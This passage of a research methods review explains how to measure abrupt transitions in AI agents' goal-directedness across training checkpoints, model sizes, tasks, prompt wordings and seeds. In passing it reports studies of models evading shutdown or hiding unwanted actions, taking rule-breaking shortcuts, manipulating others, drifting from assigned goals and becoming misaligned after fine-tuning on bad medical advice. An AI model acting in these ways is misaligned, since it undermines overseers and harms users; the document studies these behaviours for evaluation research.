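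The method needs more samples as the rate falls, since each success takes 1/*p* samples on average. Two newer methods need fewer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, in which a second model that produces the behaviour more often supplies the samples, and the evaluator weights each sample by how likely the original model was to write it. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) needs no second model. It periodically shifts sampling towards partly written answers that look likely to end in the behaviour.

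### When acting at random already succeeds

Hu and colleagues restrict PassUntil to tasks on which random guessing never succeeds. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random passes a quarter of the time, so sampling stops after about four attempts and the result reflects luck. Open-ended questions can also have this problem. Hu and colleagues removed nine of their 50 film questions because the titles were common words, which small and large models produced by chance about equally often.

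This is a serious restriction for goal-directedness because its natural zero point is a random policy, which often does fairly well. In the block world of Everitt and colleagues, block heights are spread evenly between 5 and 10 cm, so a tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm. A tower of the tallest two of three blocks averages 16.25 cm. The average difference between random and perfect performance is therefore 1.25 cm, while the height of a single random tower has a standard deviation of about 2 cm. Testers should therefore judge each tower against what was possible with the same blocks, as Everitt and colleagues do in their simulations.

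Distinguishing the invented agent's *q* of 0.51 from the chance level of 0.50 takes about 19,600 samples for 80% power. If the chance level were zero, a single success would be enough to show above-chance performance, and an agent with a success rate of 0.01 would have an 80% probability of succeeding at least once in 160 samples.

A researcher can push the chance level close to zero by requiring a long sequence of right actions. Random choice completes the 20-step task about once in a million attempts. The agent with *q* = 0.60 completes it about once in 27,000, which PassUntil can measure. But at *q* = 0.55, a success takes 156,000 attempts on average, which is above the cap. A long sequence also compounds the chance of error at each step, which makes whole-task success a poor guide to the shape of a change. For a short task with a high chance level, a large fixed sample is the better choice.

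### Spacing the checkpoints

A smooth change looks like a jump if it happens entirely between two consecutive checkpoints. Suppose checkpoints 5 and 6 are at training steps 5,000 and 6,000, and *q* climbs evenly from 0.60 to 0.90 between steps 5,100 and 5,900. The recorded scores are then identical to those in the jump series.

The researcher can separate the two cases with the refinement test, which halves the spacing between checkpoints, as with the 20-step score earlier, and checks whether the largest rise also halves or stays the same size. The table compares the smooth series, the 800-step climb, and a jump within a single training step.

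| Spacing in training steps | Largest rise, smooth series | Largest rise, 800-step climb | Largest rise, one-step jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 250 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 125 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

If the full rise still appears between checkpoints 125 steps apart, the change took at most 125 steps, rather than at most 1,000. Halving the spacing only once may not show whether the change was gradual, because a 300-step climb might fall entirely within one 500-step half of the original gap.

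Noise can look like a jump in this test because random differences between checkpoints do not shrink when the checkpoints are closer together. Each checkpoint therefore needs enough samples to detect the smaller rises. Distinguishing 0.60 from a midpoint value of 0.75 takes about 150 samples per checkpoint, five times as many as detecting the original rise.

*Testing for jumps in a discretely observed process* (Aït-Sahalia and Jacod, 2009) develops a similar formal test for share prices. One version raises every change between neighbouring observations to the fourth power and adds up the results, then does the same using only every second observation. The ratio of the second sum to the first approaches 1 if the price jumps, because the jumps dominate both sums, and 2 if it only wanders randomly. The ratio is 8 for the smooth series, because using every second observation doubles each change,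 which multiplies its fourth power by 16, and halves the number of changes. It is 1 for the jump series. Pure sampling noise gives about 0.5, so noise in the scores lowers the ratio and makes a false detection of a jump more likely. The 800-step climb also gives 1, because dropping checkpoints adds no information about what happened between them.

Thinning the checkpoints is still an easy way to check whether a conclusion depends on their spacing. *Mode Dynamics* (2026) reports such a check on the main patterns of change in small networks during training. The overlap with the patterns found at 100-step spacing fell to 0.85 at 200 steps and 0.53 at 1,000 steps. A result that changes this much when half or more of the checkpoints are removed might change again if checkpoints were added.

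The finest possible spacing is one gradient step, and some changes still look abrupt at that spacing. In *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026) trained models to prefer one word over a near-synonym, such as "shame" over "guilt", and measured the preference after every step. On some sentences, nearly all of the change happened in one step. The jumps still occurred when the words' numerical representations stayed fixed, which ruled out a reorganisation of those representations as the cause. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni attribute the discontinuity to the softmax, the final operation that turns a model's scores into probabilities. A jump can therefore pass the refinement test without reflecting the internal change a researcher is looking for.

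### Why model sizes are harder to refine

Published comparisons usually include only a few model sizes because each size needs its own training run. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) notes that with five models spread over many orders of magnitude, a steep but smooth S-shaped curve can look discontinuous. It analyses dozens of models from many families and finds smooth curves on four tasks that earlier work had labelled emergent.

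That analysis had to change the horizontal axis to get so many points. Training compute is not comparable between model families, so the axis shows a general capability level estimated from other benchmarks. If several abilities jumped together at some model size, that estimate would jump too, and the curve could still look smooth.

Models within one family also differ in more than size. Between the smallest and largest models of Hu and colleagues, the batch size grew from 0.33 to 5.51 million tokens, the number of training steps from 2,196 to 8,900, and the training data from 0.72 to 49 billion tokens. A jump between two sizes could therefore come from any of these differences, or from the training seed. Neighbouring checkpoints from one run are easier to compare because they share their history.

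### Spending a fixed budget

The usual way to save effort is to sweep the whole range coarsely and then sample more densely where the score rises fastest. *Change-point estimation under adaptive sampling* (Lan, Banerjee and Michailidis, 2009) analyzes this approach for a curve with a single jump. The error in the jump's location shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* when *n* measurements are spread evenly, and in proportion to 1/*n*² when they are taken in two stages. The paper recommends an equal split between stages, with about 35 to 50 measurements in each. The main danger is narrowing the second stage's range so much that it misses the jump. The paper's simulations somewhat overstate the gains because they leave out the worst of these misses. The method also assumes that a jump exists, so it can't show that there is one.

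Suppose a researcher can draw 3,600 samples from the invented agent. The first half provides 200 samples at each of the nine checkpoints. If the steepest rise is between checkpoints 5 and 6, the second half provides 200 samples at each of seven new checkpoints, spaced 125 steps apart in that gap, and 200 fresh samples at each of checkpoints 5 and 6. If two intervals are almost equally steep, the researcher should cover both at a wider spacing. Repeatedly testing the midpoint and keeping the steeper half would narrow the gap to 125 steps with only three new checkpoints, but it would reveal less about the shape of the change.

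The new checkpoints have to come from the same run. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) recorded training statistics every 100 steps without saving the network, then selected the interesting steps with a rule fixed in advance. It then retrained from the same seed, saved the network only at those steps, and checked that it matched the original run. For a large model, saving often and deleting the surplus later is usually more practical than retraining.

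The sweep must also start early enough. *Subspace Chronicles* (2023) had to train its own early checkpoints because the first public one came at step 20,000 of the language model's training, when performance on many tasks had already settled.

The coarse sweep is safer than relying on a signal already available from training, such as the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the training data push the weights to change, because behavior can change well after that signal peaks. In *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, Arnold and Lörch (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice, which made it misbehave on unrelated questions too. They tested every second step of a 397-step run, with 500 answers to each of eight prompts, or nearly 800,000 answers. The gradient norm peaked at step 59, but the model's answers as a whole changed fastest around step 83,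 and their alignment with human values changed fastest around step 97. A narrow window around step 59 would have missed both changes. The study's resolution is also coarser than its two-step spacing suggests, because the comparisons averaged ten checkpoints on each side to reduce noise.

Choosing the steepest interval also introduces a bias, since an interval can be the steepest partly because noise exaggerated its rise. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) warns of the same problem when developers keep whichever checkpoint scored best. In the smooth series, every true rise is 0.05. With 30 samples per checkpoint, the largest observed rise averages about 0.2, and about half of all sweeps would meet the earlier criterion of a 0.20 rise between neighbouring checkpoints. With 200 samples, the largest observed rise averages about 0.11, and fewer than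 1% of sweeps would meet that criterion.

The remedy is to choose the interval using the first stage and estimate the size of the rise from the second stage alone. This is why the budget above includes fresh samples at checkpoints 5 and 6. Fresh samples correct for chance variation in sampling but not between training runs. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that the step at which a capability appears is partly random, so an interval chosen in one run may miss the same change in the next.

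## Deciding how to combine tasks and prompts

A test of goal-directedness usually contains several tasks, often with more than one wording of each prompt, and researchers tend to report the average score. This average can rise smoothly even when the score on every task jumps, because the jumps can happen at different points. A change in the mix of tasks can also make the average jump when the scores on individual tasks haven't changed.

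### How an average misleads

Suppose a researcher tests the invented agent on ten tasks at eleven checkpoints. On every task, *q* jumps from 0.60 to 0.90, but each jump falls between a different pair of consecutive checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First task to jump | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
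| Fifth task to jump | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mean of all ten | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The mean rises by only 0.03 per checkpoint, less than the 0.05 of the smooth series. With enough samples, a researcher could see that the mean rises in discrete steps, because each step stays at 0.03 even when the checkpoints are closer together. But detecting one step near the middle of the rise takes about 3,000 trials per checkpoint, whereas 29 trials on the task that jumped would be enough. Averaging across training runs can spread out a jump in the same way.

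The reverse error occurs when the mix of tasks changes. Suppose the agent stays at 0.50 on five tasks and at 0.95 on five others throughout training, for a mean of 0.725. If a software fault removes the first five tasks from checkpoint 6 onwards, the mean jumps to 0.95. A clearer prompt introduced halfway through training could have the same effect. So could a change in the number of trials per task, if the researcher pools all the trials instead of averaging the tasks' rates. To avoid this, the researcher should use the same tasks, wordings and weights at every checkpoint. If a task fails to run at one checkpoint, the researcher should exclude it from the mean at every checkpoint.

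Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) ran into both problems in *Read and Ignore*. They gave ten language models open-ended instructions such as "Do what you want." in folders of realistic public-service records, and compared the results with runs in a nearly empty folder. The models wrote a file or set themselves a task in 18.7% of runs with records and 16.0% without, a difference small enough to be chance. Leaving out two of the models changed these figures to 12.1% and 7.7%, a gap that would count as significant if it were the only one tested. The overall difference was also small partly because models shifted in opposite directions. With records, Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose by 21.6 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8B's fell by 15.4. Kozachek and Srivastava therefore also averaged the size of each model's shift, ignoring its sign. The average was 7.5 points, whereas it exceeded 3.6 points only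 5% of the time when the runs were randomly relabelled. The same statistic would help where easy and hard questions trend in opposite directions, as they do in some tests of coherence.

### Smooth totals made of abrupt parts

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research team, illustrates how much averaging can smooth performance curves. Five AI models worked for 12 hours at a time on 134 demanding tasks in areas such as software engineering and formal mathematics. Curves for single tasks included long plateaus and abrupt breakthroughs. Performance averaged over all the tasks closely followed a smooth S-shaped function of the logarithm of time (*R*² = 0.998), and the fit improved steadily as more tasks were included. These curves track working time within a run, not training, but averaging can smooth training curves in the same way.

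A similar account may explain why training loss looks smooth. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the skill quantisation model, in which a network learns separate skills one at a time and its loss is roughly the sum of the frequencies of the skills it has not yet learned. Learning a skill that one example in a thousand requires lowers the loss by only 0.001, however abruptly the network learns it. Barez and colleagues therefore warn that a total loss curve without a bump is no evidence against a transition, and they suggest measuring individual capabilities at every checkpoint.

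Plotting each skill separately does not always reveal jumps. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) tracked individual skills in models learning to solve algebra problems. Copying appeared abruptly, but later skills, such as finding an answer by elimination, improved gradually and together. Selecting which problems to plot can also make jumps look more common than they are. *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) plots problems on which a model's accuracy jumped during reinforcement learning, but these are a chosen subset of the problems the model learned late in training.

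### Splitting the loss by example and direction

One example can depend on several skills, so even the loss curve for that example may hide a breakthrough in one of them. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra therefore split the loss both by example and by direction of weight change.

They picture each breakthrough as a sigmoid, a curve that is flat, then steep, then flat again. The slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes, so if one sigmoid levels off while the next steepens, the total keeps a nearly constant slope. For example, if ten breakthroughs of equal size have midpoints 100 training steps apart, and each needs 220 steps to go from 10% to 90% complete, the slope of their sum varies by less than 1% in the middle of the climb.

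The POLCA method treats a network's weights as a point that training moves through a space with one dimension per weight. It first builds up a set of a few dozen directions in this space. At regular intervals during training, it adds the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, leaving out any part that earlier directions already cover. It then drops directions along which the average loss does not fall over training, since these mostly reflect back-and-forth movement.

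Next, POLCA estimates how much of the change in each example's loss came from movement in each direction. For an example *x*, a direction *b* and weights θₜ at checkpoint *t*, this share is approximately

⟨*b*, ∇*L*(*x*; θₜ)⟩ × ⟨*b*, θₜ₊₁ − θₜ⟩

The first factor is how sensitive the example's loss is to movement along *b*, and the second is how far the weights moved in that direction. The full formula adds a small correction for curvature. Summing these shares over training gives one curve for each pair of example and direction. The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN then groups examples whose curves have similar shapes and sets outliers aside. It clusters each direction separately, so an example that needs two skills can belong to two groups.

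The first experiment used a model with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Clustering the ordinary loss curves largely separated the digits of the answer by position, because the model learned the positions at visibly different times. The clustering did not separate digits that needed a carried 1 from those that did not. Even in the best cluster, only 51% of digits involved a carry, close to the share in random sums. With POLCA, 97% of the digits in the best cluster involved a carry.

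Kangaslahti and colleagues then trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. In one cluster, the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. In another direction, the loss fell for noun phrases that rename the noun before them and rose for similar phrases that do not, such as items in a list. Averaging the loss over both groups would partly cancel these changes.

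The study's count of hidden breakthroughs needs more caution. The study dates a breakthrough to the point where a curve bends most sharply, and calls it hidden if this point comes, on average across the cluster, after the ordinary loss has levelled off. In the arithmetic experiment, 35.5% of POLCA's clusters met this definition and none of the clusters from ordinary loss curves did. But even a gentle curve has a point where it bends most, so the definition identifies when a change happened without measuring how abrupt it was. A control experiment with randomly chosen directions is more reassuring, since only 3.1% of its clusters qualified. A breakthrough along one direction is also evidence about the model's internal mechanism rather than about a jump in behaviour, because the example's total loss may still fall smoothly.

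### Adapting the method to goal pursuit

Goal pursuit has no token-by-token loss, so a researcher would need a substitute that changes smoothly with the weights. The best candidate is the log-probability of the action that serves the goal minus that of its main alternative, measured at a fixed decision point in each scenario. If the agent's reasoning up to that point were also fixed, the researcher wouldn't need to average over many samples of it.

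The choice of directions would also need testing. The directions in which the training loss has the highest curvature may have little to do with goals, so the researcher should try those in which the new score has the highest curvature.

The number of scenarios is a bigger obstacle. Kangaslahti and colleagues required at least 150 examples per cluster and used 5,000 digits in the arithmetic experiment, while goal tests have far fewer scenarios. Their method also needed closely spaced checkpoints and compute-intensive curvature calculations, and they tried it only on small models.

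A researcher without access to the weights can still examine the results for each example separately. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested 16 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 76 tasks that test for behaviour such as evading shutdown or hiding unwanted actions. Between the end of supervised fine-tuning and step 100 of reinforcement learning, the number of tasks that elicited such behaviour rose from 19 to 28, because 20 tasks began to elicit it and 11 stopped.

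These switches are weak evidence of jumps on single tasks because the model gave only one answer per task at each checkpoint, and the count used a pass mark of 0.5 on a judge's score. At step 100, a second judge disagreed with the first on 37% of the answers. A researcher would need several answers per task at each checkpoint, and the judge's full scores, to draw a usable curve for each task.

### Which tasks belong in one average

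Pooling tasks makes sense if they measure the same thing. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether ten models would take shortcuts in seven workplace tasks, each in eight variants. In most variants the shortcut broke the rules. The models took it in 5.1% of runs, but three of the tasks accounted for 84.9% of these cases. Across the models, blocking the legitimate route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while making a permitted shortcut useless lowered it by 7.6. If a model suddenly began to take the shortcut every time in one of the 56 combinations of task and variant, its average would rise by only 1.8 points.

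The ranking of models by how strongly they show a tendency can also change with the task. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, ranked six models by how often they manipulated others in five settings, including bargaining, sales and debate. The rank correlation between pairs of settings averaged 0.055, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. With only six models, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.45, so no single pair is strong evidence. But a strong common trait should have made the average of the ten pairs clearly positive.

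Everitt and colleagues, by contrast, found that models ranked in roughly the same order on all four of their combined tasks. Those tasks all use the same toy-block world, which may explain the agreement. Tasks that rank models differently are poor candidates for a single average, although these rankings compare finished models and don't show how scores change over training.

### Keeping prompts apart

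The wording of a goal can affect how firmly an agent pursues it. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) describes agents that traded simulated stocks while messages pushed them away from their assigned goal. Reminding the agents that profit was their only goal reduced this drift significantly, and the reminder affected more capable models more. The effect of wording may therefore grow during training, in which case two wordings of the same task would produce differently shaped goal-directedness curves.

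*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) used the same simulation with newer models, which took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted. GPT-5-mini kept fully to its goal only if the prompt stated that it had to use the whole budget, including stocks it already held. That instruction made little difference to most of the other models. When the researchers reversed the goal partway through, agents almost always followed either the old goal or the new one, so an average halfway between the two would describe hardly any run.

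Kozachek and Srivastava measured how often two small models acted under open-ended instructions, rather than how they pursued an assigned goal. They tested four rewordings of the prompt in four scenarios, running each combination ten times per model. The share of runs in which the model wrote a file or set itself a task ranged from 30% to 100% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0% to 50% for Qwen2.5-7B. Llama did so in 32 of 40 runs after "There is currently no task for you to complete" but in only 17 of 40 after "No task has been assigned to you." Wording may not explain the whole spread, because Llama's rate also went from 53% to 100% when they repeated an identical prompt. Researchers should therefore also rerun an unchanged prompt to see how much the results vary without rewording.

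Changes in layout seem to matter less than changes in wording. *AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) tested about 11,150 variants of 1,530 questions. Paraphrases and synonyms changed agents' answers 19.7 percentage points more often than reordering, reformatting or added distractions did.

The main danger in detecting transitions is that a prompt's wording can change where the jump appears. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how likely an agent was to adopt an opinion as more of its peers held it. All five wordings of the prompt gave S-shaped curves, but the curves differed somewhat in steepness and position. If such shifts also occur along training, averaging over prompts will make a jump look gradual. Suppose five wordings each produce a rise from 0.60 to 0.90, two of them between checkpoints 5 and 6 and the other three each in a separate gap.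 The average never rises by more than 0.12 in one gap, so it stays below the threshold of 0.20.

The researcher should keep the curves for different prompt wordings separate if the wording could affect when a jump occurs. Averaging them is reasonable if the wordings are interchangeable and the researcher only wants to know how the agent behaves on average. Prompts that encourage the agent to try hard are meant to change its effort, so they belong in a separate condition.

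A compromise is to align the curves before averaging them. The researcher uses half of the samples to find each curve's steepest interval, then uses the other half to compute the curves again, shifts them so that these intervals coincide, and averages them. The average of five jumping curves then rises by 0.30 over the aligned interval, and the average of five copies of the smooth series rises by 0.05. Splitting the samples avoids the bias that comes from choosing the steepest interval and measuring its rise on the same data.

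### The price of searching many curves

Thirty tasks, each in ten wordings, give 300 curves, and nine checkpoints give eight comparisons per curve. The table shows how many false rises to expect if nothing changes and each comparison has a 5% risk of showing a false difference. The last two columns again use the Bonferroni correction, which divides a total risk of 5% among all the comparisons. They are calculated for an 80% chance of detecting a given jump from 0.60 to 0.90.

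| Curves | Comparisons | False rises without correction | Samples per curve and checkpoint | Samples in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.2 | 47 | 423 |
| 10 | 80 | 2 | 67 | 6,030 |
| 50 | 400 | 10 | 81 | 36,450 |
| 300 | 2,400 | 60 | 96 | 259,200 |

The correction only doubles the samples needed per curve, so most of the extra samples come from the number of curves. A less strict alternative, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported jumps. It suits a search for candidates that the researcher will retest with fresh samples.

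Neither correction accounts for steadily rising curves, which can produce significant differences without any jump. The researcher can estimate how many false alarms to expect by fitting a smooth curve to each set of results, simulating new data from it with the same number of samples, and counting the jumps the search finds in the simulated data. The random directions served a similar purpose for POLCA.

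Researchers can avoid much of the search by finding the largest rise in each curve and averaging those rises, rather than averaging the curves first and then looking for a jump. Ten tasks that jump at different times then score about 0.30, while ten copies of the smooth series score 0.05 plus whatever noise adds. The baseline should again come from the simulated data.

### A sharp boundary in difficulty

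A fixed model can fail abruptly as a task gets harder, which is different from an abrupt change in the model. Song and Cai found such failures in their study of world-model collapse, where agents had to keep track of a simulated world. In a fine scan of one family of puzzles, the abrupt failure occurred at a state size of about 10 for Llama-3 70B, 14 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 16 for GPT-4o and 19 for GPT-4o mini.

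In most of the failed runs that Song and Cai analysed near the boundary, the agent's record of the world became wrong before its first invalid action, typically two steps earlier. The boundary therefore seems to reflect the agent's ability to keep track of the world rather than its pursuit of a goal. Song and Cai chose these puzzles for their main tests partly because a pilot had shown a large drop in success, so the result doesn't show how common sharp boundaries are. Their two other environments also had boundaries, but with different shapes.

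A sharp boundary in difficulty can make scores jump during training even if the model improves steadily. Suppose training moves the boundary by 1 per checkpoint, from 10.5 at checkpoint 1 to 18.5 at checkpoint 9. A test that uses only puzzles of size 14 goes from complete failure at checkpoint 4 to complete success at checkpoint 5. Each size from 11 to 18 has the same jump between a different pair of consecutive checkpoints, so the average across these sizes rises evenly by 12.5 points per checkpoint.

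The ten tasks at the start of the section follow this pattern, so jumps on single tasks do not by themselves establish a transition in the model. If the tasks jump in order of difficulty, one steadily improving ability is the more likely explanation. In that case, the researcher should estimate the boundary at every checkpoint and use its position as the score. A transition would appear as a jump in the boundary, for instance from 11 to 17 between neighbouring checkpoints.

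The same applies to model size. Song and Cai tested four models, which are too few and too different from one another to show whether the boundary moves smoothly as models get larger. GPT-4o mini even succeeded at larger task sizes than GPT-4o, so a test at task size 17 alone would have made the smaller model look far better.

### Choosing the level before seeing the data

Researchers should average two curves only if the hypothesis being tested predicts that both will jump at the same checkpoint. If the hypothesis is that training connects one mechanism for pursuing goals across all tasks, the average over tasks should be the main score, with the separate curves as a check. If the hypothesis is that the agent learns to pursue goals in one kind of task at a time, each kind needs its own curve. Different prompt wordings should also have their own curves, unless an earlier training run has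 shown that their jumps coincide. If the tasks form a scale of difficulty, the main score should be the position of the boundary on that scale.

A budget of 20,000 trials over nine checkpoints allows about 29 curves, with 76 trials per checkpoint for each curve. Ten tasks in five wordings would require 50 curves, so testing two wordings of each task is better than averaging all five.

Before testing the first checkpoint, the researcher should write down the tasks, wordings, weights, treatment of failed runs, minimum rise and correction for multiple comparisons. If the results suggest a better grouping, the researcher should test it on new data. Zaman and colleagues did this after their first five settings suggested that difficulty drives some kinds of manipulation, while instructions and incentives drive others. They registered a prediction for a sixth setting before running it, and all six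 models behaved as predicted.

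## Repeating training runs with different random seeds

When a score jumps between two model sizes, the cause may be the training seed rather than the size. Repeating the training at each size with different seeds tests this directly, and also shows whether the runs form two clusters.

### What one run per size can hide

Suppose a researcher trains the invented agent at nine model sizes, and every run ends with a *q* of either 0.60 or 0.90. Size affects only the chance that a run ends at 0.90.

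| Model size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs at 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Mean *q* | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Most common *q* | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | tie | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The mean rises by 0.03 with each step up in size. The mode (the most common outcome) jumps from 0.60 to 0.90 once more than half the runs reach 0.90. But some runs reach 0.90 at every size, so there is no size at which the agent first becomes able to reach it.

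A researcher who trains one agent per size sees neither curve. On average, the nine results contain two rises of 0.30 and 1.2 falls. In 19% of cases they contain one rise and no falls, like the jump series, but the rise can come between any two adjacent sizes. A researcher who tests only sizes 4, 5 and 6 has a 24% chance of seeing no change.

Suppose there is a real threshold in scale, so that every run ends at 0.60 up to size 5 and at 0.90 from size 6. One run per size would then always show a single rise. A fall would be strong evidence against a threshold, but a single rise is only about five times as likely with a threshold as by chance. Repeating the runs on either side of the jump is more informative. With the shares in the table, three new runs at size 5 would all end at 0.60, and three at size 6 all at 0.90, only 2.7% of the time. A steeper change in the odds is harder to rule out,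 because if the shares of runs ending at 0.90 were 0.2 at size 5 and 0.8 at size 6, the same result would occur 26% of the time.

Measuring the shares themselves takes many more runs. Distinguishing a share of 0.4 from one of 0.6 takes about 94 runs at each size, by the formula that gave the number of samples per checkpoint.

### Hundreds of runs on counting and addition

Zhao and colleagues ran an experiment on that scale. They trained small language models of different sizes, varying depth (number of layers) and width separately. At each size, they used 250 seeds for counting and 200 for addition. The counting models had to write out all the numbers between two given ones. They were trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested on sequences of 60. The addition models were trained on lengths of up to 35 digits and tested on 40.

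At many sizes, the runs split into a cluster that could handle the longer problems and a cluster that could not. When the team plotted one run per size, some seeds gave a sudden jump and others a nearly straight line. The same seed number produces unrelated initial weights in networks of different sizes, so using it at every size does not make these curves more meaningful.

On addition, the most common accuracy across runs jumped at a certain model size, while the mean rose more gradually. The team then counted every run with more than 20% accuracy as a success. Both the share of successful runs and their average accuracy rose gradually, except between two and three layers. On counting, mean accuracy fell over part of the range as models became wider because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful runs kept improving. A mean goal-directedness score could likewise fall because fewer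 runs are strongly goal-directed, rather than because each run pursues the goal more weakly.

Because exact-match scoring could have produced these clusters, Zhao and colleagues also used a continuous error score:

error = average over test examples of max*ᵢ* *L*(*xᵢ*)

Here *L*(*xᵢ*) is the model's loss on token *i* of the correct answer, so the score takes the worst-predicted token of each example. Averaging over all tokens would have hidden the failures, because most tokens are easy. The runs still clustered under this score.

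Zhao and colleagues conclude that the chance of success changes gradually with model size over most of the range, but that the split into two clusters appears abruptly. No addition model succeeded at the smallest sizes. Highly successful runs then appeared suddenly at three layers, or at a width of two attention heads per layer, without a single cluster first stretching and slowly dividing. They take this point to be the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only at considerably larger sizes, so a researcher with one run per size would probably put the threshold too high.

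The transition may be less abrupt than it appears. If none of 200 runs succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5%, so a few lucky runs may succeed below the apparent minimum.

### From toy models to pre-trained ones

Hundreds of full training runs are too expensive for large models, so the team also took existing Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and reinitialised the final attention layer and the output layer with random weights. They then trained the whole network on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. The main text gives 80 runs per mixture, but an appendix gives only 20 for the mixtures tested on the larger model.

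With 5% exam questions in the mixture, most runs of the smaller model scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, one cluster of runs stayed near zero and another scored at least 25%, which is chance level. Above 20%, all runs scored around chance or better. The larger model already did so at 10%.

Part of the gap in accuracy arises because a model that learns the format gets 25% by guessing. The clusters that also appeared in the loss on the correct answers are stronger evidence. For the smaller model at 10%, Hartigan's dip test, a test for more than one cluster, gave *p* < 0.001. The general training loss formed a single smooth cluster, so it did not reveal the split.

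Partial reinitialisation is only a rough substitute for full retraining. All the runs inherited the same pre-trained layers, so the experiment measured how much chance affects relearning an answer format rather than acquiring abilities for the first time. It is unclear whether this overstates or understates the variation between full training runs, because sharing layers makes the runs more alike, but randomising a layer disturbs the model far more than changing the data order would.

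Full retraining of small models supports the main finding. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* examined ten fully trained Pythia language models at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, while all ten learned it at both 160 and 410 million. The models that learned it did so at different training steps, with larger models learning earlier on average. The probability of the right answer, a continuous score, also jumped between neighbouring checkpoints. When the researchers copied attention patterns from just after the jump into the checkpoint before it, the earlier checkpoint showed most of the improvement, which is good evidence that the mechanism changed.

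This variation in timing makes clusters harder to interpret. If every run eventually jumps, but at a random step, the runs will form two clusters at any checkpoint between the first jump and the last. The researcher has to train the low-scoring runs for longer to learn whether they will jump at all.

Some changes vary much less between seeds. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* studied attention heads that help a model continue patterns from earlier in a text. Across three seeds, the standard deviation of the step at which they formed was only about 2% to 16%, depending on the training set-up. Average scores can also be more stable across seeds than individual answers. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) found similar benchmark accuracy across ten runs at each of the same five Pythia sizes, with just two outlying runs. But models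 trained with different seeds agreed only moderately on individual answers, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### When the seed decides the goal

Seeds can change which goal an agent pursues, as well as its capabilities. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 small agents to find an object in a maze. In one experiment, 100 agents that differed only in their seed learned to reach a yellow line. The test mazes contained a green line and a yellow gem instead. Many agents preferred the line, while others preferred the gem. Most remained highly capable, reaching an object in about 4 steps, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random. Their preferences probably differed because a yellow line is visible in both the red and green channels of the image,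 and chance determined which channel each agent relied on.

Zhao and colleagues ran a similar experiment on grammar. They trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two different rules, and then tested them on sentences where the rules gave different answers. Most three-layer runs followed the correct rule about 70% of the time, while most six-layer runs always followed it and some never did. Each run was more consistent with the larger model, but which rule it followed depended on the random seed.

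A mean over runs can hide this completely. Suppose half of the invented agent's runs come to pursue the named goal with a *q* of 0.95. The other half pursue a rival goal just as strongly, so they take the action that serves the named goal only 5% of the time. The mean *q* is then 0.50, the same as for agents that choose at random. The researcher should therefore plot every run and also score the rival goal where one is plausible.

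### Testing for two clusters

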